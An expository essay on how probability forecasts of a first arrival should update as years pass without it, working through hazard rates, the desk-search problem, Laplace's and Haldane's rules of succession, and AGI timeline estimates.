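# Updating arrival-time forecasts when an event keeps not happening

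## What it means to update on an event not having happened

An arrival-time forecast is a prediction of when something will first happen, such as a fusion plant feeding a grid or someone proving a given conjecture. A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over many possible dates instead of a single date, and may reserve some probability for the event never happening. If some of those dates pass without the event, she has to move the probability she gave them to later dates or to "never".

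Much of the recent argument about such forecasts concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Seventy years have passed since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the usual starting date for serious work on AGI. Basic probability theory shows that this wait alone doesn't imply that AGI is far off, as some people believe, or that it must be close after so much work, as others do.

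The arrival time T is the unknown date at which the event first happens. The cumulative probability F(t) is the chance that the event has happened by time t, and the survival function S(t) = 1 − F(t) is the chance that it has not. The hazard rate at time t is the chance per unit of time that the event happens then, given that it has not happened before. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, a paper on why things with long pasts often have long futures, writes the hazard as the probability density of T at time t divided by S(t). It follows that S(t) is e raised to the power of minus the area under the hazard curve up to t. With a hazard of 0.05 a year for ten years, the area is 0.5 and the chance that the event has still not happened is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. Any one of these functions is enough to calculate the others.

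### The rule for conditioning on a blank

Suppose the forecaster has reached time s and the event has not happened. Of the probability she started with, F(s) lay on dates up to s, and she now knows that all those dates are wrong. What remains is 1 − F(s). For the event to arrive by some later time t, it has to fall between s and t, and F(t) − F(s) of the original probability lies there. Her new chance is that slice as a share of what remains:

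P(T ≤ t, given T > s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

Updating on an event not having happened is ordinary conditional probability. Let F(t) be the prior probability that the event happens by time t, and let S(t) = 1 − F(t). If the event hasn't happened by time s, the probability that it still won't have happened by a later time t is S(t)/S(s). Different rules of thumb about elapsed time are mostly proposals about which F to start from.

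The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts to which we can apply the rule. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 80%. Assuming that it does happen before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives an F of about 20% for 2039, 40% for 2050 and 60% for 2065, and F reaches 80% for 2100. The figure for 2050 is 40% rather than 50% because it includes the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100. These are medians of separate answers, so perhaps no single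 expert holds exactly this distribution, but it is good enough to illustrate the arithmetic.

If 2039 ends without AGI, we remove the 20 percentage points assigned to arrival by then and rescale the remaining 80 to total 100. The chance of AGI by 2050 falls from 40% to (40 − 20)/80, or 25%. The chance by 2065 falls from 60% to 50%, and the chance by 2100 from 80% to 75%.

### Three numbers that people confuse

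Whether a long wait should make a forecaster more or less hopeful depends on which quantity she is forecasting. It might be the chance that the event happens by a fixed date (such as the end of 2050), the chance that it happens in the coming year, or the median remaining waiting time, which is the number of years from today until the chance that it has happened reaches one half.

The chance by a fixed date cannot rise merely because nothing has happened. It equals 1 − S(t)/S(s), and as s moves forward S(s) can only shrink, so the fraction can only grow. It stays level in two odd cases: the forecaster gave no chance at all to the period that has just gone by, or she was certain from the start that the event would beat the deadline. (All this concerns deadlines. If the question is whether one event will come before another, the chance may drift either way while neither happens.)

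The chance of the event happening in the coming year, by contrast, can rise or fall with the hazard rate, because the one-year window moves forward as time passes. The median remaining wait can also rise or fall.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, tested how well people distinguish the fixed-date chance from the next-step chance. In one of their problems, there is an 80% chance that an assistant has put a letter in a desk, and if it is there, it is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers. A searcher opens the drawers one by one. The chance that the letter is in the desk is 78% after one empty drawer, 67% after four and 33% after seven. At the same three points, the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 11% to 17% to 33%. The easiest way to get these figures is to imagine two more drawers, both locked, that stand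 for "somewhere else". The letter is then equally likely to be in any of ten drawers, and the searcher rules out one each time she finds a drawer empty.

Of 61 students, 12 recognized that with each empty drawer, the chance of finding the letter in the next drawer rises and the chance that it is in the desk falls. None got all the numbers right. A common mistake was to treat one of these probabilities as constant. One student insisted that the letter was in the desk with probability 80%, "and that's it!" Falk and colleagues suspect that introductory statistics was partly to blame. Students learn there that past coin tosses don't affect the next one, and some applied this lesson to the search, where each failure does narrow the possibilities. The chance for the next drawer rises only if the searcher remembers which drawers she has opened. If she is so distracted that she may open the same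 drawer twice, a failure doesn't reduce the number of drawers she might open next, and both chances fall.

A forecaster's probability falls as long as the event doesn't happen, but she shouldn't lower it in advance, because the event might still happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the general law: before she sees the evidence, the average probability she expects to hold afterward must equal her present one. In the desk example, the searcher starts with an 80% probability that the letter is in the desk. She has a 10% chance of finding it in the first drawer, which would raise the 80% to 100%, and a 90% chance of finding nothing there, which would lower it to about 78%. Weighted by their chances, these two outcomes average 80%, so she should expect a probable small drop and an improbable large rise.

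Forecasters rarely learn only that the event hasn't happened. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They moved their dates earlier less than three months after their previous forecast. Time passing without the event would by itself have lowered their probability of arrival before 2028, but they raised it because of other news, chiefly an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate.

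### Three forecasts with the same median

Take three forecasters who all say "even odds within five years". They mean different things by it.

One forecaster is certain the event will come within ten years but has no idea when, so her distribution is uniform from 0 to 10. Her hazard rate is 1/(10 − t), which rises over time. Another thinks that as long as the event hasn't happened, it has the same chance of happening in every year, with a hazard rate of 0.139 per year. Her distribution is exponential, with a median of five years because 0.139 × 5 is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The exponential distribution is memoryless, which means the time still to wait does not depend on the time already spent waiting. Ord's example is a radioactive particle, which is no closer to decaying after a century than it was at the start. The third forecaster uses the survival function S(t) = 5/(5 +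 t), so her hazard rate is 1/(5 + t), which falls over time.

Five years pass and nothing happens.

With the uniform distribution, the dates from year 5 to year 10 are now equally likely, so the median is year 7.5 and the median remaining wait is 2.5 years. With the exponential, the median remaining wait is still 5 years, the same as on the first day. With 5/(5 + t), the survival probability is now one half and falls to one quarter when 5 + t reaches 20, in year 15, so the median remaining wait is ten years. Ord discusses the pure form of this curve, in which the median further wait always equals the time already elapsed. The extra 5 in the version here makes that wait five years longer. The curve's average wait is infinite, so it makes sense to compare medians.

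| | Uniform, 0 to 10 years | Exponential, 0.139 a year | S(t) = 5/(5 + t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by year 8, at the start | 80% | 67% | 62% |
| Chance by year 8, after 5 empty years | 60% | 34% | 23% |
| Chance in the coming year, at the start | 10% | 13% | 17% |
| Chance in the coming year, after 5 empty years | 20% | 13% | 9% |
| Median remaining wait, at the start | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
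| Median remaining wait, after 5 empty years | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |

(The uniform column with a deadline at year 8 is the desk problem again: ten equally likely places, eight of them within reach.)

So three people who started with the same median forecast, and then saw the same five years pass without the event, should now disagree by a factor of four about how much longer to wait. Nothing in those five years favours one answer over the others. They disagree because their priors had different shapes from the start. A forecaster who reports only a median leaves out that shape, which determines how the expected remaining wait changes as time passes without the event. A rising hazard suits a search through a finite list, while a falling hazard often reflects ignorance about how hard the problem is, since each failure makes it less likely that the problem is easy.

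The median date, as opposed to the median wait, never moves earlier when the only news is that the event hasn't happened. In the example it moves from year 5 to year 7.5, 10 or 15. The probability rules require some recession, though people often treat a receding date as a sign of bad faith ("it's always twenty years away"). Call the present s and the current median date d. Since S(d) has to remain half of S(s), d moves back, per year that passes, by the hazard at s divided by the hazard at d. If the forecaster expects the hazard to be higher around d than it is now, the date recedes by less than a year per year and the wait shortens. If she expects it to be lower, the wait grows.

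In the survey's figures, the median wait for AGI first shortens and then lengthens, without any change in the respondents' underlying views. Linear interpolation between the known points gives a median arrival date of around 2057 as of 2026, about 31 years away. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2039, the median becomes 2065, 26 years away. If it still hasn't arrived by the end of 2050, the median is about 2082, 32 years away, and if it hasn't by the end of 2065, the median is 2100, 35 years away. I would not rely on the exact years, but the reversal has a clear cause.

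Most of it comes from the 20% probability that the median expert assigned to no AGI this century. That probability would rise to 50% if AGI had still not arrived by the end of 2065.

### How much an empty year is worth

An uneventful period is evidence only so far as the forecaster expected something to happen in it. The conditioning rule makes this exact. Rearranged, it shows that the chance of arrival by t drops by

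(F(s) / (1 − F(s))) × (1 − F(t))

and the fraction at the front is simply the odds she had given on the event having come by now. Imagine two people who both put 50% on arrival by 2040. One had put 30% on arrival by 2030, the other 1%. If 2030 ends with nothing, the chance for 2040 falls to 29% for the person who expected an early arrival and to 49.5% for the one who did not. They saw the same blank, and only one of them learned much from it.

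For the same reason, the choice of when to start counting affects the forecast. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that if 1956 was the first year people seriously tried to build AGI, its absence before then is not very informative.

Forecasters can also update when an event other than the arrival itself fails to happen. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes a forecaster who had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 "pretty plausible", did not see it, and lowered the chance of AI fully automating AI research before 2028. That update was sound because the forecaster had expected otherwise. Todd (2026), however, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, later scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had mostly expected slower progress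 than occurred.

On the survey's figures, the yearly chance of AGI before 2039 averages about 1.7%, so 18 months without it would lower the probability of AGI by 2050 only one or two percentage points. News about the pace of progress can easily outweigh that.

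## How years of failure shift weight between easy, hard and impossible

A forecaster's hazard rate can fall from year to year merely because she doesn't know how hard the problem is. Suppose that when work starts she has three hypotheses. The problem may be easy, with a 5% chance of success every year, or hard, with a 0.5% chance every year, or impossible. She gives these hypotheses weights of 30%, 50% and 20%. Her chance of success in the first year is the weighted average of the three rates, which is the effective hazard:

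0.30 × 5% + 0.50 × 0.5% + 0.20 × 0% = 1.75%

Seventy years go by without success. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies each weight by the probability of seventy straight failures under that hypothesis:

- Easy: 0.30 × 0.95^70 = 0.30 × 0.0276 = 0.008
- Hard: 0.50 × 0.995^70 = 0.50 × 0.704 = 0.352
- Impossible: 0.20 × 1 = 0.200

The products add up to 0.560, the chance she initially gave to seventy years of failure. Dividing each product by that total gives new weights of about 1.5% for easy, 63% for hard and 36% for impossible. The effective hazard is now about 0.39% a year, less than a quarter of what it was.

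It may help to picture 1,000 problems, of which 300 are easy, 500 hard and 200 impossible. After seventy years about 8 of the easy ones are still open, along with 352 of the hard ones and all 200 of the impossible ones. No problem has changed; the easy ones have mostly left the pile. Ord, who works through the same effect with a radioactive isotope of unknown half-life, writes that "the change is in the observer, not in the object being observed". (Ord uses a continuous range of rates instead of three, which produces a power law.)

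### Which years do the work

| Empty years | Easy | Hard | Impossible | Effective hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 1.75% |
| 10 | 21% | 56% | 23% | 1.33% |
| 20 | 14% | 60% | 26% | 1.01% |
| 30 | 9% | 62% | 29% | 0.77% |
| 50 | 4% | 64% | 33% | 0.51% |
| 70 | 1.5% | 63% | 36% | 0.39% |
| 140 | under 0.1% | 55% | 45% | 0.28% |
| 200 | under 0.1% | 48% | 52% | 0.24% |

More than half of the seventy-year fall in the effective hazard comes in the first twenty years, and less than a tenth comes in the last twenty. Late failures are as strong evidence as early ones, since every empty year cuts the odds of "easy" against "hard" by the same 4.5%. But that cut lowers the probability of "easy" by a full percentage point in the first year and by less than a tenth of a point in the seventy-first, because the probability is already so low by then. Ten more empty years after the seventieth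 would lower the effective hazard only from 0.39% to 0.36%.

On these numbers, a forecaster who has already updated on seventy years of failure should barely change her forecast after a few more. But this result depends on her giving no weight to rates between 0.5% and 5% a year. If she had also considered a rate of 1.5%, that hypothesis would have kept about a third of its initial weight after seventy failures, before renormalizing, and further decades of failure would still shift her forecast.

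Each year the event doesn't happen, a hypothesis loses weight if its yearly chance is above the effective hazard and gains weight if it is below. The hard hypothesis therefore gains weight from the easy one for about fifty years, then starts to lose weight once the effective hazard drops below 0.5%.

### The hypothesis that always gains

Under the "impossible" hypothesis, the event has zero chance of happening each year. That is below the average, so the hypothesis gains weight with every empty year. How fast it gains depends only on how unlikely the failure was across all three hypotheses. After s empty years its weight is 0.20/S(s), where S is the survival function averaged over the three. The weight rises from 20% to 20.4% in the first year. By year seventy it is rising by just over 0.1 percentage points a year, and it doesn't pass 50% until year 183.

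The prior weight on "impossible" also caps the chance that the event ever happens. If that weight is 0.20, S can never fall below 0.20, so a forecaster cannot consistently give more than an 80% chance of arrival by any date, however remote the date and however optimistic she is about the easy and hard cases. The cap falls as failures mount, reaching 64% after seventy years. A forecaster who starts with zero weight on "impossible" has no such cap, but no length of failure can persuade her that the event is impossible, because updating divides her prior weight by S and so leaves it at zero.

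The choice matters for nearer dates as well. If we drop "impossible" from the example and share its 20% between the other two in proportion, the chance of success in the 74 years after the first seventy is 33%. With "impossible" left in, it is 21%. (For a count that starts with AI research in 1956, those 74 years end in 2100.)

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson) runs this calculation for AGI, starting in 1956 with a 20% weight on impossibility and the rest on a rule that lowers the yearly chance of success after each failure. How much the weight on impossibility grew by 2020 depended heavily on the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first year. The weight reached only 21% with a first-trial probability of 1 in 1,000, but 29% with 1 in 100 and 67% with 1 in 10. A higher first-trial probability makes the years of failure stronger evidence of impossibility,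 and past a certain point raising it lowers the forecast: 1 in 50 gave a 7.9% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1 in 10 gave only 5.9%.

Davidson finds such large swings toward impossibility implausible, and takes them as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1 in 20. Rejecting a prior because its results look wrong is reasonable, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks 67% is about right.

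### What weight impossibility deserves for AGI

Human brains are the obvious reason to keep the weight on "impossible" low. Blind evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, so human engineers can probably produce it too. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) sets out this argument and credits it to Hans Moravec and David Chalmers, among others. Moravec drew a comparison with flight, since birds showed that a heavier-than-air machine was possible long before anyone built one.

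The argument seems decisive against the claim that "no physical system could do this", but it gives much less support to the idea that engineers will succeed soon. Shulman and Bostrom point out a selection effect. Everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, and that would be true even if it evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. So we can't infer from our existence alone whether intelligence is easy or extremely hard to produce. They look for evidence that avoids this problem, such as the timing of evolutionary steps and abilities that evolved more than once. They conclude that this evidence rules out many particular ways intelligence might be exceedingly hard to evolve, and should raise our confidence in human-level AI. But under some views of how to reason about selection effects, extreme difficulty remains consistent with the evolutionary record.

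The existence of brains mostly moves weight from "impossible" to "possible but perhaps extremely hard", which hardly matters for a forecast about this century. A problem with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being solved each year has a 99.9% chance of staying open for seventy years. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, make a similar point by imagining a coin toss each year that decides whether AI arrives. If the yearly chance were 10%, fifty-six years without AI would have a probability of only 0.3%. But those same fifty-six years barely change the relative odds of an expected wait of 200 years and one of two million years.

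"Impossible" in such a calculation is therefore best read as "effectively never". Davidson does something like this, raising the weight on "impossible" to cover the view that AGI needs so many separate breakthroughs that a century of work would almost certainly not produce them all. The category can also include futures where people give up, or where they relabel each success so that nothing ever counts. These outcomes are easier to believe in than strict impossibility.

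Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that it is strictly impossible for a machine to achieve AGI, although they agree that the brain is entirely physical. They reason that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and that human intelligence comes from a complex system that can't be adequately modelled from its data. This is because the system is non-ergodic, meaning roughly that averages over its past don't settle down to values that stay reliable in future. A common reply is that a quantum computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the simulation would need the equations and exact starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles and their surroundings, which nobody can obtain.

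This is a good answer to someone who proposes to copy a brain particle by particle. But AGI requires only a machine that does the same tasks equally well, and evolution produced brains without modelling anything. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, lays out the premises of Landgrebe and Smith's earlier book and defends the opposing view, that human intelligence is computational and that emulating a brain may be possible. The weak point seems to be the premise that if our brains are computers, we get by in a world of complex systems only by modelling some of them accurately enough to rely on. Landgrebe and Smith say that people respond well to situations they haven't prepared for, so at least one kind of physical mechanism copes without a full model of what is coming. They would need a further reason why only living things can have such a mechanism.

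Polls give a rough idea of how common it has been to believe that advanced machine intelligence is impossible. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports that two of 35 poll respondents at a 2011 conference on machine intelligence gave answers implying that human-level machine intelligence is impossible. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that a quarter of 80 AI researchers answered "never" when asked about superintelligence, which is a higher bar. These shares of respondents aren't probabilities, and both polls are old.

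A few percent seems enough weight for AGI being strictly impossible, since brains already show that general intelligence can exist. For "effectively never", the 10% in Davidson's central estimate and the 20% in the cautious one are both defensible. Whichever figure is used, elapsed time is weak evidence for revising it. In the worked example, seventy years without AGI raise the weight from 20% to 36%, and a single finding that is twice as likely if AGI is achievable as if it isn't would bring it back down to 22%.

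### Searching a desk

Under every hypothesis so far, the event has the same chance of happening each year, no matter what people tried before. A search through a finite list is different, as in the desk problem of Falk and colleagues. After n empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the next one is 1/(10 − n), which rises from 10% at the start to 33% after seven empty drawers. The chance that it is in the desk at all is (8 − n)/(10 − n), which falls from 80% to 33% over the same search. The two chances are equal at that point because only one drawer is left.

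The chance of success at the next step rose in the desk example but fell in the example with easy, hard and impossible problems. Both results follow from the conditioning rule, which divides the probability she first gave to the next step by the probability that the failures have not ruled out. Each desk drawer started at 10%, so the chance rises as the divisor shrinks. After seventy years of failure, the divisor has also shrunk, to 56%, but she originally gave success in year 71 a probability of only 0.22%, against 1.75% for the first year, because an easy problem would almost certainly have been solved long before. Dividing 0.22% by 56% gives the earlier figure of 0.39%.

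The effect of repeated failures on the forecast depends on how the searcher checks the desk. If she forgets which drawers she has tried, "in the desk" behaves like an easy problem, with a 1 in 8 chance at every attempt, and "somewhere else" behaves like an impossible one. Her failures are weaker evidence against the desk than the orderly searcher's. After seven of them, the chance that the letter is in the desk is 61%, and the chance of finding it on the next attempt has fallen from 10% to 7.6%.

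In about two-thirds of the answers that Falk and colleagues collected from their first group of students, the student mistakenly held one number fixed. Some kept the desk's probability at 80%, which makes the last drawer 80% likely to hold the letter. Others kept each drawer's probability at 10%, which gives the desk only a 10% chance when one drawer is left, instead of the correct 33%. Ten students answered fifty-fifty in at least one problem.

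The idea of two locked drawers came from a correct solution by a pre-college student in Jerusalem, and the researchers then tested whether it helped others. Of 54 students who saw the desk drawn with two locked drawers, 18 solved the problem correctly. In a second group of 109, 44% gave correct chances for the unlocked drawers as a whole and 67% did so for the next drawer.

All of these students also tried a problem about a late-night bus. There is a 60% chance that buses are still running, and if they are, one will come before midnight, with equal chances for each of six five-minute slots. The arithmetic is the same as for the desk, with the 40% chance of no bus matching the four locked drawers out of ten. None of the 163 students solved it, including those who had just solved the desk problem. Falk and colleagues suggest that locked drawers let people see the outcomes they can't check,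 while a bus stop has no visible equivalent. A forecaster waiting for a new technology also has nothing to show her the probability she has put on "never", and she can easily forget that it grows as the wait continues.

The LessWrong post *hope function* applies the desk problem to checking each year whether anyone has created AI. Unlike the drawers of a desk, the years don't run out, so the chance of success can rise with each failure only if the forecaster has some other list that does.

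Davidson considers one such list for AGI, made up of amounts of computation. It runs from 10^21 arithmetic operations, about what it might take to run a human brain for two weeks, to 10^41, an estimate of the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. Each tenfold step gets 4% of the probability, and the remaining 20% lies above 10^41. If every earlier step fails, the chance that the next one succeeds rises from 4% at the first step to 1 in 6 at the last. Davidson prefers this model to the main rule for anyone who is confident that 10^41 operations would be enough. Without that confidence, more of the probability belongs above 10^41, and the chance rises more slowly.

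Falk and colleagues also note that a searcher may overlook the letter. If she misses it half the time when it is there, then after one unsuccessful search of all eight drawers, the chance that it is in the desk is still 67%. Researchers can also overlook a solution, since a method that failed with one decade's equipment may work with the next decade's. A forecaster who treats that method as an empty drawer rules it out too soon.

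## Laplace's rule of succession applied to a first arrival

The example with easy, hard and impossible problems used made-up weights and yearly chances. Laplace's rule of succession is meant to avoid such choices. It assumes that every trial has the same chance p of success, and that before the first trial all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely.

If the forecaster knew p, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)^n. Averaging over all the values of p gives the survival function:

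S(n) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

The chance of exactly n failures and then a success is S(n) − S(n + 1), which comes to 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Dividing by S(n), as the conditioning rule requires, gives Laplace's rule for a first arrival:

P(success on the next trial, given n failures) = 1/(n + 2)

By the same rule, the chance that k further trials also fail is S(n + k)/S(n), or (n + 1)/(n + k + 1).

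The rule can also be proved without calculus. We draw a random number between 0 and 1, called the bar, and then another for each trial. A trial succeeds if its number falls below the bar. After n failures, the bar is the lowest of the n + 1 numbers drawn so far. The next trial succeeds only if its number is the lowest of all n + 2, which has a 1 in n + 2 chance of happening. People often remember the result as adding one virtual success and one virtual failure to the real record, so that n failures become one success in n + 2 trials.

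Laplace's own example was the sunrise, where the first arrival would be the first morning without one. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, recounts how Laplace took recorded history to be 1,826,213 days long and put the odds on another sunrise at 1,826,214 to one. The rule is meant for someone who has only the record, and Laplace added at once that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons.

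A limited supply of trials does not by itself change Laplace's answer. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad considered drawing without replacement from an urn with a finite number of balls, where every proportion of black to white is equally likely. He got the same answer as Laplace, whatever the size of the urn. The desk problem has a different answer because the searcher knows that the desk holds at most one letter.

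### Seventy years without AGI

Davidson applies the rule to AGI by treating each calendar year after 1956 as a trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021. The chance of AGI in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 1 − 65/81, or about 20%.

At the end of 2026 the count is 70. The chance for 2027 is 1/72, or about 1.4%, down slightly from 1.5% six years earlier. The chance by the end of 2036 has fallen to 10/81, or 12%, because six of the sixteen years have passed. Under this rule, the median remaining wait is always n + 1 trials, so it has grown from 65 years to 71, and the median date has moved from 2085 to 2097.

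The rule now gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2050, while the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave about 40%. The experts have seen AI improve, but the rule uses only the number of years that have passed without AGI. Critics who call the rule too optimistic mean that this number alone doesn't justify so high a probability, which can be true even if AGI is close.

### Even odds in the first year

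With no failures yet, the rule gives the first trial a 1/2 chance of success. Someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year, 91% within ten years, and 98.5% by the end of 2020.

Davidson regards this as a severe fault, because everyone knows in advance that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The early optimism also raises today's forecast. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year is that it hasn't come so far, whereas a forecaster who expected a long project from the start has that expectation as a second reason. Davidson therefore lowers the first-trial probability, which also lowers the later forecasts.

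The 50% comes from the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favor one over another. Zabell points out that we are never quite that ignorant, because understanding an event's description requires knowing something about it. John Maynard Keynes asked whether, for people who know no Arabic, every statement in Arabic has an even chance of being true.

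In the discussion under Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), the forecaster Nuño Sempere defended Laplace's rule, partly on the grounds that the Dartmouth organizers were "gloriously optimistic". But they proposed only that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer, which is much less than AGI. Davidson doubted that they would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year, and thought they would have been wrong to. Even in a list of some of the best examples of fast, dramatic technical progress, Davidson found that the average milestone took more than 50 years, and the list left out projects that failed.

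Sempere also suspected double counting. If we call AGI "highly ambitious" because 65 years of work didn't produce it, and lower the first-trial probability for that reason, we count the same failures twice. Davidson conceded that hindsight might have made the proposed range of first-trial probabilities too low. That worry is fair when choosing between, say, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. But it does little to support the 1 in 2 that Laplace's rule gives, because a machine able to do nearly all human work would have looked ambitious in 1956 too.

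### Years, months or decades

Laplace's rule doesn't fix the length of a trial, so the forecaster has to choose one. If the forecaster divides the first ten years into m trials, the chance of success within those years is m/(m + 1). That is 83% with two-year trials, 91% with one-year trials and 99% with monthly trials. These forecasts for AGI differ only because of the trial length. Each length implies a different prior, because the rule gives even odds of success on the first trial, however long it is. Even odds on the first month is a much bolder forecast than even odds on the first two years.

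Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give an example of the same problem after some data have come in. Two seismologists have watched a region for a decade and recorded no earthquakes. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet. The other uses ten yearly trials and gets 52%. The figure approaches 50% as the trials get shorter.

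Sempere replied that the choice of trial length stops mattering once enough time has passed. This is nearly right for AGI today. From the end of 2026, the rule gives a chance of AGI by the end of 2036 of 11.1% with ten-year trials, 12.3% with yearly trials and 12.5% with monthly trials. Davidson agreed, but noted that trial length stops mattering only after the rule's initial assumptions imply that AGI should very likely have arrived already. The forecasts are close because the years without AGI have outweighed a bad prior.

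The Jeffreys prior, another standard prior for ignorance, has both faults in a milder form. It puts more weight than Laplace's on values of p near 0 and near 1, which amounts to half a virtual success and half a virtual failure. After n failures, the next trial has a 1/(2n + 2) chance of success. That chance still starts at 1/2, and with yearly trials it makes AGI 82% likely in the first ten years. After many failures, though, it is about half what Laplace's rule gives. Switching to the Jeffreys prior lowers Davidson's figure for AGI by 2036, as of 2020, from 20% to 11%. As of the end of 2026, the Jeffreys figure is 6%.

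### A rule without trials

Sevilla and Erdil get rid of the unit by getting rid of trials. They suppose that events arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, as in a Poisson process, where the chance of no event in a time T is e^(−λT). They then look for a prior over λ that comes out the same whether we measure time in days or years. If f is the density of that prior, it has to satisfy

c × f(cλ) = f(λ) for every positive c

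and only densities proportional to 1/λ do. Such a prior gives equal weight to every tenfold range of rates. Rates between one event a century and one a decade get as much weight as rates between one a decade and one a year.

These tenfold ranges continue without end in both directions, so their total weight is infinite, and statisticians call such a prior improper. It can still give sensible answers if the data make the weight at both ends finite. Seeing S events in a time T multiplies the density by λ^S × e^(−λT). The exponential factor makes the weight on fast rates finite, because those rates would almost certainly have produced more events. The λ^S factor does the same for slow rates, as long as S is at least 1. The chance of no event in the next t years is then (1 + t/T)^(−S).

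For a first arrival, S is zero, and the total weight on slow rates stays infinite. Seventy years without the event are almost equally likely whether it comes once in a million years or once in a billion, so neither range loses weight to the other, and there are infinitely many slower ranges. Together they outweigh all the rates at which the event might happen within a human lifetime. The formula therefore gives a probability of (1 + t/T)^0 = 1 that the event won't happen in the next t years, however large t is. Sevilla and Erdil call this absurd, though it does reflect the lack of any evidence in the data that the event can happen at all.

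Their fix is to add one virtual success, as if the event had occurred once:

P(nothing in the next t years, given T empty years) = (1 + t/T)^(−1) = T/(T + t)

The virtual success multiplies the density by one more factor of λ, which turns the 1/λ prior into a flat one. A flat prior gives rates between 1 and 10 a year ten times the weight of rates between 0.1 and 1 a year, so the very slow rates that caused the problem start with almost no weight.

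Two other arguments lead to the same formula. Eric Neyman suggested letting the length of the trials in Laplace's rule shrink toward zero, which gives T/(T + t) in the limit. The other starts with simple computer programs that print k zeros and then ones forever, with a prior weight of roughly 1/k². After N zeros, the chance of at least N more is one half. This argument, too, leaves out the program that prints only zeros, so it assumes that the event will happen eventually.

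For AGI the new rule changes little. With T = 70 the chance by the end of 2036 is 10/80, or 12.5%, and the median remaining wait is 70 years, exactly the time already elapsed. (The formula is also the one that J. Richard Gott reached by a quite different argument, which the next section takes up.)

The rule also remains optimistic when the record is short. After one year of work on any problem, however hard, it gives an even chance of success in the second year and a 91% chance within the next ten. After one week, it gives an even chance of success in the second week. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short. They also warn against using it to forecast much further ahead than the record goes back. They consider it safe once the record is long enough to outweigh the forecaster's initial beliefs.

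Whether seventy years is long enough for AGI depends on those beliefs. The forecaster with the easy, hard and impossible hypotheses would give a 3.7% chance of success in the ten years after the seventieth, less than a third of what the time-invariant rule gives. She had put half her weight on the problem taking 200 years on average, and seventy failures are only weak evidence against that.

The virtual success has another awkward effect. Someone who has seen no events in 70 years now gets the same forecast as someone who has seen one. To separate them, Sevilla and Erdil recommend adding the virtual success in every case, which raises the second person's chance of an event in the next ten years from 12.5% to 23%. (They make an exception when the record starts with an event by construction, because that first event was bound to be there.)

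### Leaving room for "never"

Under Laplace's rule, the chance of k more failures, (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), approaches zero as k grows, so the rule implies that any event is certain to happen eventually. Zabell applies the formula to the sunrise and finds that after 5,000 years without a missed morning, the chance of another 4,000 is only 56%. This happens because the uniform prior spreads its weight over a continuous range and so gives the single value p = 0 no weight. Zabell observes that giving p = 0 no weight is a strong opinion, not a neutral one.

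In 1919 Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch pointed out that a prior with some weight placed exactly on the end points avoids the problem. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, credit the biologist J. B. S. Haldane with the first concrete rule of this kind, in 1932. Haldane's rule starts with even odds between "no exception ever" and Laplace's uniform prior. After n trials without the event, the two hypotheses compare as follows:

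- "Never" predicted the whole record with certainty.
- The uniform prior gave it a chance of 1/(n + 1).

The odds on "never" are therefore n + 1 to 1, so its probability is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The event can occur on the next trial only if "never" is false, which has probability 1/(n + 2). Multiplying this by Laplace's figure, also 1/(n + 2), gives the event a chance of 1/(n + 2)² on the next trial. After ten empty trials, the chance that the event occurs within the next eleven is 50% under Laplace's rule and about 4% under Haldane's.

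Jeffreys answered in 1933 with a version that gives "never", "always" and everything between a third of the weight each. (This is separate from the Jeffreys prior above.) *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes a more general suggestion, which is to reserve an adjustable share of the prior for the two extremes. For a first arrival, the first failure rules out "always", which leaves Haldane's rule.

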